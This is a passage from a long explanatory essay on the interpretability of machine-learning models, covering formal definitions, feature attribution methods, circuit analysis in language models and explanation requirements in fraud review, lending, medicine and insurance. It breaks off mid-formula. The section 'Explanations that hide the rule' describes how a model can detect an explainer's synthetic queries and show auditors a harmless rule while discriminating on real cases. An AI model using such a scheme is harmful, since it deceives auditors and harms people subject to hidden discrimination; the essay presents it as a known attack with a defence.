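In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), the group agrees that being able to predict a model is essential but not enough. They hypothesise that four conditions together are sufficient. They call these conditions symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a change, as a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

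Inference equivariance is one of the four. Another, information invariance, means that one can replace the inputs with a much smaller set without losing anything relevant to the output. If the city's network took 300 facts about each tenant but only rent, income and children affected the score, one could drop the other 297 and check the equation on those three.

Concept-closure invariance requires words to apply to the same things for the model as for the person. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, "black" can be translated into French as "noir" but not as "un", which applies to different objects. Similarly, if the network's input for "children" counted every resident under 25, a tenant who thought it meant under-18s would misread every explanation that mentioned it.

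Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the person can reason about. For example, a model might give a high score when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and a low score when neither or both are. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot match this model with any choice of weights. The sum would have to rise when either input changes from 0 to 1, so it would be highest when both are 1, where the model's score is low. A researcher who can also reason about a term that switches on only when both inputs are 1 can match the model exactly by giving that term a negative weight. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

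Barbiero and colleagues disqualify traditional feature attribution because it uses all the original inputs and doesn't guarantee that a smaller sufficient set exists. Merry and colleagues also deny that attributions are explanations on their own, since a list of numbers is not a hypothesis about what the model does, though it can be evidence for one. So neither formal approach accepts feature attribution as it stands, although respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues mentioned this kind of method most.

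The student's limits are an input to the theory. Barbiero and colleagues describe a user by a class of mental models with properties such as linearity, which are "assumed to be given". *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, is more explicit. It calls interpretability "inherently subjective" and makes the target user a parameter of the theory. Different premises about the user produce different but consistent theories, much as different postulates produce different geometries. The version the paper develops has three symmetries instead of four.

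One of its tests shows how much the result depends on the premises. If a user can reason only about straight-line relationships, the output at any point must equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side. The rent score meets this condition. For example, the tenant would score 100 with an income of £1,400 and 50 with £1,600, and the average is the 75 she gets with £1,500. The city's decision does not meet it. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average for £1,400 and £1,600 is one half, but she gets 0 with £1,500. The city's one-line policy therefore counts as not interpretable to her, although hardly anyone has trouble understanding a pass mark. The calculation is correct, but the premise that she can reason only about straight-line relationships is wrong.

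### Is a universal definition possible?

Two other proposals depend just as heavily on the audience. In *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025) say that one model explains another for an observer if the observer perceives the first as close to the second and less complex. Their definition of an observer includes a number for each building block of a model, which represents how much stress the observer feels when dealing with that block. They call the assignment of these numbers "completely arbitrary".

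In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) defines interpretability as how far an observer can make sense of something, and explainability as the ability to construct and communicate an account meant to help someone understand an event or outcome. These are working definitions, not measurement scales. They belong to a framework for recording how an explanation was produced. The framework's inputs include the question, the audience and the context. For a given question and context, the evidence is the same for every audience, and only its selection and presentation vary.

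| Proposal | What one can check | What one has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations (Merry and colleagues) | Whether each hypothesis is true and nothing is left out | Audience, language, purpose and accepted kinds of evidence |
| Inference equivariance (Barbiero and colleagues) | Whether the person and the model reach the same results | The person's way of reasoning and a translation |
| Four symmetries (Barbiero and colleagues) | Whether the model meets all four conditions | The person's concepts and class of mental models |
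| Observer's complexity (Colombini and colleagues) | Whether the explaining model is close enough and simpler | Permitted translations and a number for each building block |
| Explanation workflow (Zhong) | Whether each claim can be traced to its evidence | Question, audience and context |

Some people conclude from this dependence that the search is hopeless. Barbiero and colleagues attribute to Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) the view that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". As they present it, the reasoning is that interpretability always depends on the user and the task. (Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had hoped in 2017 to chart a path towards a definition, are among the many people the book thanks for help with its sections and chapters.)

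Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four symmetries already refer to a human, so the definition can be universal and still allow for differences between users and tasks. They add that the lack of formal grounding has caused much of the field's confusion.

The two sides mean different things by "universal". For example, a flat could be defined as affordable if the rent is at most a third of the tenant's income. That definition is mathematical and applies to everyone, but nobody can use it to judge a particular flat without knowing the tenant's income. The formula that Barbiero and colleagues offer is universal in the same sense, because it also needs an input before it gives an answer. If Murphy is claiming that no formula will sort models into interpretable and uninterpretable for everybody, their reply doesn't contradict that claim.

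A payslip is enough to establish an income, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* has a similar check for concepts. Researchers can ask people to score examples and then see whether the model ranks those examples the same way. But the paper assumes, rather than tests, which kinds of function a person can follow, and that is where the description of the tenant went wrong.

### Does this refute the claim of subjectivity?

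The formal definitions show that an explanation can depend on its audience without being a matter of opinion, although Trott and colleagues wrote that the acceptability of explanations is "prone to subjectivity". Once someone has specified the student's class of mental models, whether the model fits that class is a mathematical fact. The errors in the PREDICT annotations are errors for every audience, whether or not the audience notices them.

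This handles the disagreement between the tenant and the city's auditor well. They count as different users because they have different knowledge and purposes, so the same explanation can succeed for one and fail for the other without contradiction.

It works less well for two tenants who have the same knowledge and purpose but still disagree. If the theory describes both with the same h, it must give the same verdict for both, which implies that one of them is mistaken. Colombini and colleagues can avoid this by giving each tenant a different set of complexity numbers. But if those numbers are arbitrary, they can be chosen to fit any pattern of disagreement, and the theory no longer predicts who will find which explanation easier. Experiments are needed to find out whether similar people do agree.

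These definitions also don't cover everything that makes an explanation acceptable. Merry and colleagues say that their framework doesn't specifically address whether an explanation is good or useful, and Zhong leaves explanation quality to separate evaluation. The tenant might understand every annotation and predict every decision, and still think the city owes her a better reason for the refusal.

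So the formal work makes the claim of subjectivity more precise without refuting it. Most of the subjectivity is now in the description of the audience, where people can see it and argue about it. This is useful to a city buying a learned policy, because a contract that requires only an "explainable" system lets the supplier choose the audience. Merry and colleagues wrote their PREDICT annotations for academics experienced with predictive models. Even with the errors corrected, those annotations would not show that PREDICT is explainable to the patients whose risk it estimates.

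## What makes high-dimensional models harder to explain?

High dimensionality makes models harder to explain, though it isn't the source of the disagreement over definitions. A large model has too many possible inputs for anyone to check, many different models fit the same data equally well, and an explanation short enough to read has to leave more out.

### Too many cases to list

The most literal complete explanation of a model is a table that gives its output for every possible input. With two yes-or-no inputs the table has four rows, and each further input doubles the number of rows. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Barbiero and colleagues use this example to show that nobody can test inference equivariance (the requirement that a person can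 predict the model's output) on every input. They wrongly say that the number of possible images exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10⁸⁰), but this doesn't affect their argument, since an image of 17 by 17 pixels would have more possible forms than that.

A table isn't always necessary. If the model outputs yes exactly when more than 50 pixels are black, that one sentence covers all 2¹⁰⁰ images. Having many inputs makes a model hardest to explain when nobody knows such a rule, or when the rule is too long to grasp.

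A linear formula with 10,000 inputs has 10,000 weights, which is too many for a person to work through by hand. A neural network with four inputs and one layer of three units has only 19 parameters, so a patient person could calculate its output. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are interpretable by nature. With enough inputs, a linear model may be less transparent than a compact network, at least by the standard of simulatability.

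However many inputs the linear formula has, a given change in one of them always has the same effect, whatever the values of the others. A tenant who asks about her income therefore needs only one of the 10,000 weights. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on any of the other inputs. If the city's network uses 300 facts about each tenant, 44,850 pairs of facts and almost 4.5 million groups of three might interact.

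### Different models that fit equally well

Suppose the city has two records of how many children each tenant has, *a* from her application and *b* from the schools. The two numbers are equal in all the city's data, so the formulas 2a, 2b, a + b and 102a − 100b all agree on each tenant's score, even though their weights are quite different. Someone reading the last formula would think that the city penalises families whose children are at school. Because all four formulas fit the data equally well, the one that training produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers it started from.

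The formulas give different results when a clerk makes a mistake. For a tenant with three children on her application but two in the school records, they give 6, 4, 5 and 106. The city could have any of these policies and be unable to tell which from past cases.

A dataset with hundreds of inputs usually has many that nearly duplicate each other, though exact duplicates are rare. When a linear model has more inputs than training examples, some other set of weights always gives the same predictions on all of those examples, even if no two inputs are alike.

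Many different models can be about equally accurate. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model with two closely related inputs, income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender retrains it 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, income may come out as the most important input about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they checked.

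Caraker and colleagues proved, in a proof checked by computer, that no ranking of interchangeable inputs can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning it puts every input in order. Suppose one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models. If it is also complete, it puts one of the two inputs first and is therefore wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They average the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie where the inputs are interchangeable.

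Averaging over models suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support. But the city used one model to turn the tenant down, and an average over 25 others doesn't describe that model. If the city retrains its model and the new one relies on a different input, the explanation should change too.

### What a short account leaves out

Most rules have no short exact description because there are far more rules than short texts. A page of 3,000 characters, chosen from a set of 100, can hold 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ different texts. With just 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible yes-or-no rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Trained models are not chosen at random from these rules, and some do have short descriptions. For the rest, an explanation that fits on a page is an approximation, and explanation methods differ in what they leave out.

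LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) drops everything except the model's behaviour near one case. The software makes many synthetic copies of the case by adding random noise to the inputs, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the goal as finding the formula g that minimises

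Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, the sum runs over the synthetic copies x′, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original case, and Ω(g) is the number of inputs that g uses. The first term favors accuracy near the case, and the second favors using fewer inputs.

The choice of π can greatly change LIME's explanation. The tenant whom the rent policy refused scored 75 and needed 100. Let f be 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. If the copies have the same number of children as she does and differ from her by less than £20 in rent and £40 in income, none scores more than 20 points above her. The city refuses them all, so LIME gives every input a weight of zero, which suggests that nothing about her mattered. With a wider neighbourhood, some copies get the grant and income has a negative weight, which suggests that her income did matter.

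Shapley values spread the difference between the model's output and its average output over all the inputs. One fixes the inputs at their actual values one at a time, in some order, and notes how much the average output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

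The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average output with only the inputs in S fixed. The number of sets doubles with each added input, from 128 for seven inputs to more than a million for 20. SHAP, the most widely used method of this kind, therefore usually estimates the values from a sample.

The formula doesn't settle how to average over the inputs that one hasn't fixed. Take the model 2a for a case with a = b = 3, and suppose that both inputs have a mean of zero. The average output is 0 with nothing fixed, 6 with *a* fixed, and 6 with both fixed. What remains is the average with only *b* fixed. If *a* varies independently of *b*, the average stays at 0, and the Shapley values are

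a: ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 0) = 6
b: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 0

If one keeps the correlation instead, then b = 3 implies a = 3, and the average with only *b* fixed is 6. The values become

a: ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 3
b: ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 3

The same calculation for the other two formulas gives these results:

| Model | Values of a and b, varied independently | Values of a and b, correlation kept |
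|---|---|---|
| 2a | 6 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| 2b | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| a + b | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Varying *a* and *b* independently distinguishes the three models, but it requires running them on tenants with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, who don't exist. Keeping the correlation avoids such tenants, but it makes the three models look identical and gives *b* half the credit in a formula that never uses it. Neither column is a mistake. Suppose *a* were a tenant's district and *b* her ethnic group, and the two always coincided. An engineer would want to know that the formula uses only the district, while an auditor would want to know that the score follows ethnic group exactly.

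### When the methods disagree

People who explain models for a living often run into such differences. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when two methods picked out different top inputs, ranked them differently, or gave the same input opposite signs. Differences in the numbers alone didn't bother them, since 24 of them thought the numbers weren't comparable. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

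Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagreed on four datasets. LIME and a version of SHAP perturb the inputs, while the other four use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. On a dataset about criminal defendants, which has seven inputs, the methods agreed moderately by some measures and poorly by others. They tended to agree less on a dataset about loan applicants, which has 20 inputs. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

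This suggests that explanation methods disagree more as the number of inputs grows, but the datasets also differed in subject, size and type of model. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked large segments of a picture in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. There were far more pixels than segments, but the methods were also different, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the disagreement.

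Some disagreement between explanations is harmless because the methods measure different things. In the rent formula, the gradient is 50 for children, 0.5 for rent and −0.25 for income. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which for the refused tenant gives 50 for her one child, 400 for rent and −375 for income. The number of children is the most important input by the first method and the least important by the second, yet both methods describe the formula correctly. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods disagreed strongly throughout their tests on tabular data. Anyone can see why they disagree by looking at the rent formula's weights, but a large network has nothing readable to compare the explanations with.

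In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were that one explanation better matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Fourteen had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used some measure of faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, but that figure is based on these 14 people.

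One response has been to train models on which explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much the methods disagree. This would spare practitioners from choosing between methods, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. For the formula 2a, two methods that both keep the correlation between *a* and *b* will each assign 3 to *a* and 3 to *b*, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the formula uses *b*.

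### What attributions can't reveal

People often use an input's attribution to infer how a model's output would respond if that input changed a little. A loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of attribution methods can fail at this task.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, a set of comparison cases. This is unrelated to complete rankings. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of one input each, every input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along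 a path from the baseline to the case. Caraker and colleagues therefore wrongly describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to guess whether the output rises or falls with income near a particular tenant. Let the specificity be how often the guess is right for models where it rises, and the sensitivity how often it is right for models where it falls, taking the worst case of each kind. The theorem states that

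specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores one half on both and does just as well.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the input can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the case, and that part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear formulas don't, and most attribution methods describe linear formulas correctly.

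An example with one input shows why the result holds. Suppose a policy scores tenants on income alone. A tenant earning £1,500 scores 75, and around that income the score falls as income rises. If the average score is 50, completeness requires the attribution for income to be 75 − 50 = 25. If the policy then changes only for incomes above £3,000, and the average rises to 100, her attribution becomes −25, even though scores around £1,500 are the same as before. Because the attribution depends on scores at incomes far from hers, she can't use it to work out how a small change in income would affect her score.

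A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether such models occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They checked these predictions by running the networks on altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method was much better than chance on images.

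Their alternative is to check directly by running the model many times with the input changed. Checking a counterfactual such as the tenant's income of £1,400 takes only one run, but larger questions need more. In their example, it took roughly 20,000 runs to learn with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten pixels, and this assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, so the number of cases becomes a problem again.

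### Explanations that hide the rule

Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit the synthetic cases on which LIME and SHAP depend to hide discrimination. In the city's real data, *a* always equals *b*, so a tenant with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0 must be a synthetic case created by an explanation method. A supplier could write a policy that discriminates whenever *a* = *b* and follows a harmless rule otherwise. The policy would discriminate against real tenants, but the explanations would mostly describe the harmless rule.

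Slack and colleagues built models like this for three datasets. The original models used only race or, for credit, only gender. They trained a second model to tell real cases from synthetic ones, and the combined system sent the synthetic ones to a rule based on one or two irrelevant inputs, or on the size of the loan repayments. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive input from first place in the explanation.

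| Dataset | LIME, one decoy input | SHAP, one decoy input | SHAP, two decoy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Crime in communities | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

The attacks on LIME left the model's decisions unchanged in every real case, but those on SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of real decisions. An attack designed for LIME also failed against SHAP, so the developer has to guess which method an auditor will use. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against both kinds of attack.

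The simplest defence is to compare the models' decisions for different groups. These models still decided real cases by race or gender alone, so an auditor who made that comparison would have noticed the difference at once. The attack works only on people who rely on an explanation instead.

### Circuits inside language models

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas mechanistic interpretability studies the calculations inside a neural network. Since about 2020, much of this work has been on language models, which predict the next word of a text. A typical explanation is a circuit, a small part of the network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that find circuits automatically and others that extract recognisable concepts from models with billions of parameters.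 According to the survey, it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the safety problems that motivate much of the work.

A standard test case is a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to", which should continue with "Anna". Researchers look for the circuit, or set of connections within the model, that is required to predict this word. They can test a proposed circuit by setting the signals on all other connections to zero and checking whether the model still gives "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom".

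A model can have more than one circuit, or set of connections, that performs the same task, although papers often refer to "the" circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The first circuit used 1,158 of roughly 32,500 connections, and the second used 1,289. Both got every sentence right, but they shared only 96 connections, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. For each of eight other language tasks, the researchers found two circuits that were also accurate and shared between 5% and 11% of the connections that either one used.

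They then ran the search 20 times on the task with the names. Together, the 20 circuits used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone got more than 90% of the sentences right, and three of them got 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using these three, it no longer found a circuit that scored above 80%. But when they split the sentences into two groups by which name came first, the search found good circuits for each group without any of the three. The evidence supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that no single connection is indispensable, but it doesn't show that the circuits have nothing important in common.

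Their explanation for the variety resembles the case of 2a, 2b and a + b. The model's preference for a word is approximately a sum of contributions from many connections. The number of possible selections of connections grows so fast with the size of the model that some very different selections inevitably have nearly the same sum. Small networks can have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found several circuits for the same behaviour in toy models, and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit.

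Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same steps, much as a programmer can write 2a or a + a. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures implement the same computation. If so, there could be only one account of the steps, even though there is more than one diagram of the connections.

Conversely, a single task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found that the circuit for each variant also worked on the other in only 43 pairs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples even with others of the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit.

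Circuits made of whole network components are more consistent than circuits made of single connections, but less informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found largely the same components from one example to the next. However, removing one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did, so circuits at this level mainly show which parts of the network are generally useful.

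Concepts extracted from inside a model have similar problems. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that responds to doctors might represent "doctor" or "man", and no example in that data can show which. The paper also cites a real case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify an internal feature for refusing requests, and found that the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to be precise enough that a test could show them to be wrong, and to hold up when someone else repeats the work on different data.

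To run such tests, Barez and colleagues suggest repeating an analysis with different random seeds and reworded inputs, and reporting which findings survive. They also suggest checking that removing a circuit harms the behaviour more than removing a random part of the same size, and testing whether people who have seen the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who haven't. According to the survey, the field currently pays more attention to how understandable its results are than to how faithful they are, which rewards "explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful".

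More than one circuit can account for the same behaviour, which matters more for some purposes than for others. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour can use any circuit that gives reliable control over it. An auditor, however, may want to rule out the use of certain information. Suppose a city used a language model to read grant applications, and researchers found a circuit that reproduced its decisions without using tenants' surnames. The model could still have another circuit that does use them. The auditor would learn more by changing the surnames on real applications and running the whole model again.

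## Why does an acceptable explanation differ between domains?

Doshi-Velez and Kim suspected that a clinician trying to prevent an error at the bedside and a moderator removing abusive posts from social media need similar explanations, even though their fields are unrelated. Both have to decide about a single case quickly.

Trott and colleagues cited Doshi-Velez and Kim for their claim about domains, but the factors Doshi-Velez and Kim list belong to the task and can cut across domains. These factors include time, expertise and whether one case or the general pattern matters. Tasks also differ in how fully the problem is specified. For example, one person may be generally curious about how self-driving cars make decisions, while another has a list of the exact sensor readings that make a car leave the road by 10 centimetres. Someone who wants to check that a car is safe in cities, but can't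 list every danger, is somewhere in between.

Expertise affects how people group information. A clinician who groups autism and ADHD as developmental disorders can take them in as one item, while a lay reader sees two. Experts may also prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller one that doesn't, so a shorter explanation isn't always better.

### Three ways to test an explanation

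These were hypotheses, and Doshi-Velez and Kim described three levels at which researchers could test them. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the help of an explanation while researchers measure whether their diagnoses improve. In a human-grounded evaluation, people, often without special training, do a simpler task, such as picking the better of two explanations or using an explanation to predict the model's output (forward simulation). A functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants. The researcher measures some property of the explanation, such as how few inputs it mentions, and assumes that earlier experiments have shown that this property helps.

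An explanation that does well in a simpler test may not do well in a more realistic one. For example, someone who can predict every refusal by the rent policy may still be unable to tell which refusals are mistakes, which a caseworker who may overrule the policy needs to know. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), neither people's success at forward simulation nor their own ratings of the explanations predicted whether the explanations would help them with a real task.

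### An experiment with fraud analysts

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) give that finding as one reason for running one of the few application-grounded tests, reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. They worked with a large online retailer whose model scores every purchase from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The system automatically approves purchases that score below 500 and rejects those above 617. Human analysts review the rest and can approve them, reject them or pass them to a senior colleague.

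The only three professional analysts available for this work reviewed 500 past purchases under each of seven conditions. In one condition they saw only the purchase data, in another they also saw the model's score, and in the other five they saw both with an explanation of the score. Three of the explanations came from feature attribution methods (LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter) and showed the six inputs that had moved the score most. The other two were placebos, one showing inputs picked at random and the other showing irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the purchase's time stamp.

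The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Amarasinghe and colleagues used sales records and the analysts' advice to estimate that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300 and blocking a genuine one costs $80. The $80 is the sum of $50 for a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and $30 for a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business.

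| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Average time | Correct decisions | Analysts "sure" of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 24% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 36% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | Similar to score alone |
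| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | Similar to score alone |

The score saved the analysts 28 seconds, about 22 of which came from referring fewer purchases to a senior colleague, since each referral added a ten-minute penalty to the measured time. Taken together, the three real explanation methods made the analysts slower again and did not significantly change revenue lost or accuracy. The analysts felt surer of their decisions but referred about as many purchases as before. They rated the placebo information as much worse but performed about as well with it.

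LIME's 11.6% loss would be serious if it were real, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from chance. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by then. But practice should have made them faster, so it doesn't explain why they slowed down when they started seeing explanations. Unlike at work, they also got no feedback on their mistakes, and they might have learned to use the explanations better if they had.

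An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021) used the same analysts and pool of purchases but reached a different conclusion. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts in that study were much less accurate with the score than with the data alone, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the purchases in that study were fraudulent, compared with a true rate of 15%. The analysts also couldn't pass any purchases on, and the researchers counted all errors equally. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all of this at once, their study can't show which change made the difference. Still, if explanations can appear useful in one study and not in another of the same task, results from one domain are weak evidence about another.

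### Lending

Someone refused a loan may want to correct an error in her records, improve her chances before applying again, or find out whether the lender discriminated against her. In the United States, Regulation B determines what the lender must tell her. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it requires the lender to give specific reasons for the refusal. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason, as the trade association America's Credit Unions explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

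The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official commentary on these rules. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. When a person made the decision, the reasons must come from the facts that person reviewed. A lender also can't just tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form. According to the appendix reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

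In other ways the law requires little. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short, and the lender doesn't have to tell the applicant what to change. The commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but it cites no study.

The law also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the rent grant were a loan. The refused tenant had 400 points for rent and −375 for income. If people who barely passed averaged 410 and −330, her largest shortfall is in income, at 45 points. If all applicants averaged 480 and −300, her largest shortfall is in rent, at 80 points against 75 for income. For a linear formula, the comparison with all applicants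 gives the same numbers as Shapley values. So although the law requires true reasons, two lenders using the same formula could truthfully put different reasons first.

Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal despite recent changes. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about these notices, one on lenders' use of complex algorithms and the other on the sample forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). It said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. None of the three main changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the reasons for a refusal.

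One of the three does affect how much a notice can achieve. The CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis to identify lending practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). A notice is a poor substitute for that analysis because it explains one refusal and can't reveal a pattern across many. Compliance with the rules also doesn't show that notices work. Researchers would have to find out whether people who receive them correct more errors or do better when they reapply.

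### Clinical care

A clinician is trained in diagnosis and has to decide whether to accept or overrule the model's suggestion. At a workshop that Bhatt and colleagues ran in 2020, a participant from healthcare said that clinicians won't feel comfortable vetoing a model unless they know how it works and when it fails. Another participant wanted to know how confident the model was, because some diseases are better understood than others, and thought that clinicians should decide how confident a model must be before it may suggest a rare disease.

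Neither request is for a list of the inputs that mattered most. A confidence level is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about 90 of every 100 diagnoses given with 90% confidence are right. Bhatt and colleagues note that deep learning models' probabilities often fail this test, especially for cases unlike the training data. Confidentiality also rules out some explanations. A doctor might find it helpful to see similar past patients, but participants thought that medical privacy law made any explanation based on training data unlikely to be used in the clinic.

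A 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to measure the benefit of an explanation. Five anaesthetists reviewed recordings of past operations and judged the risk that the patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the anaesthetists did better with a system that showed a predicted risk and a SHAP explanation than they did unaided. But none of them saw the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole improvement, as the score did for the fraud analysts. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a trial needs a group that sees only the prediction. It also needs cases in which the model is wrong, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion will look skilful whenever the model is right.

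### Insurance pricing

An actuary has to justify prices to regulators, customers and reinsurers, so she needs to understand the whole pricing model as well as single prices. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adopt the idea that experts in each domain should list the requirements for an interpretable model, and that a model qualifies only if it meets all of them. They drew up a list for insurance from traditional pricing models and earlier research:

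- The model gives an exact description of how each input affects the output.
- It shows which inputs interact, and how.
- It ranks the inputs by importance.
- It leaves out inputs that make little difference.
- It respects known one-way relationships, such as higher premiums for worse claims records.
- Its output changes smoothly where it should, for example with age.

They then built a model to fit the list. Leaving out some scaling weights, its form is

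g(expected claims) = β + Σ sᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

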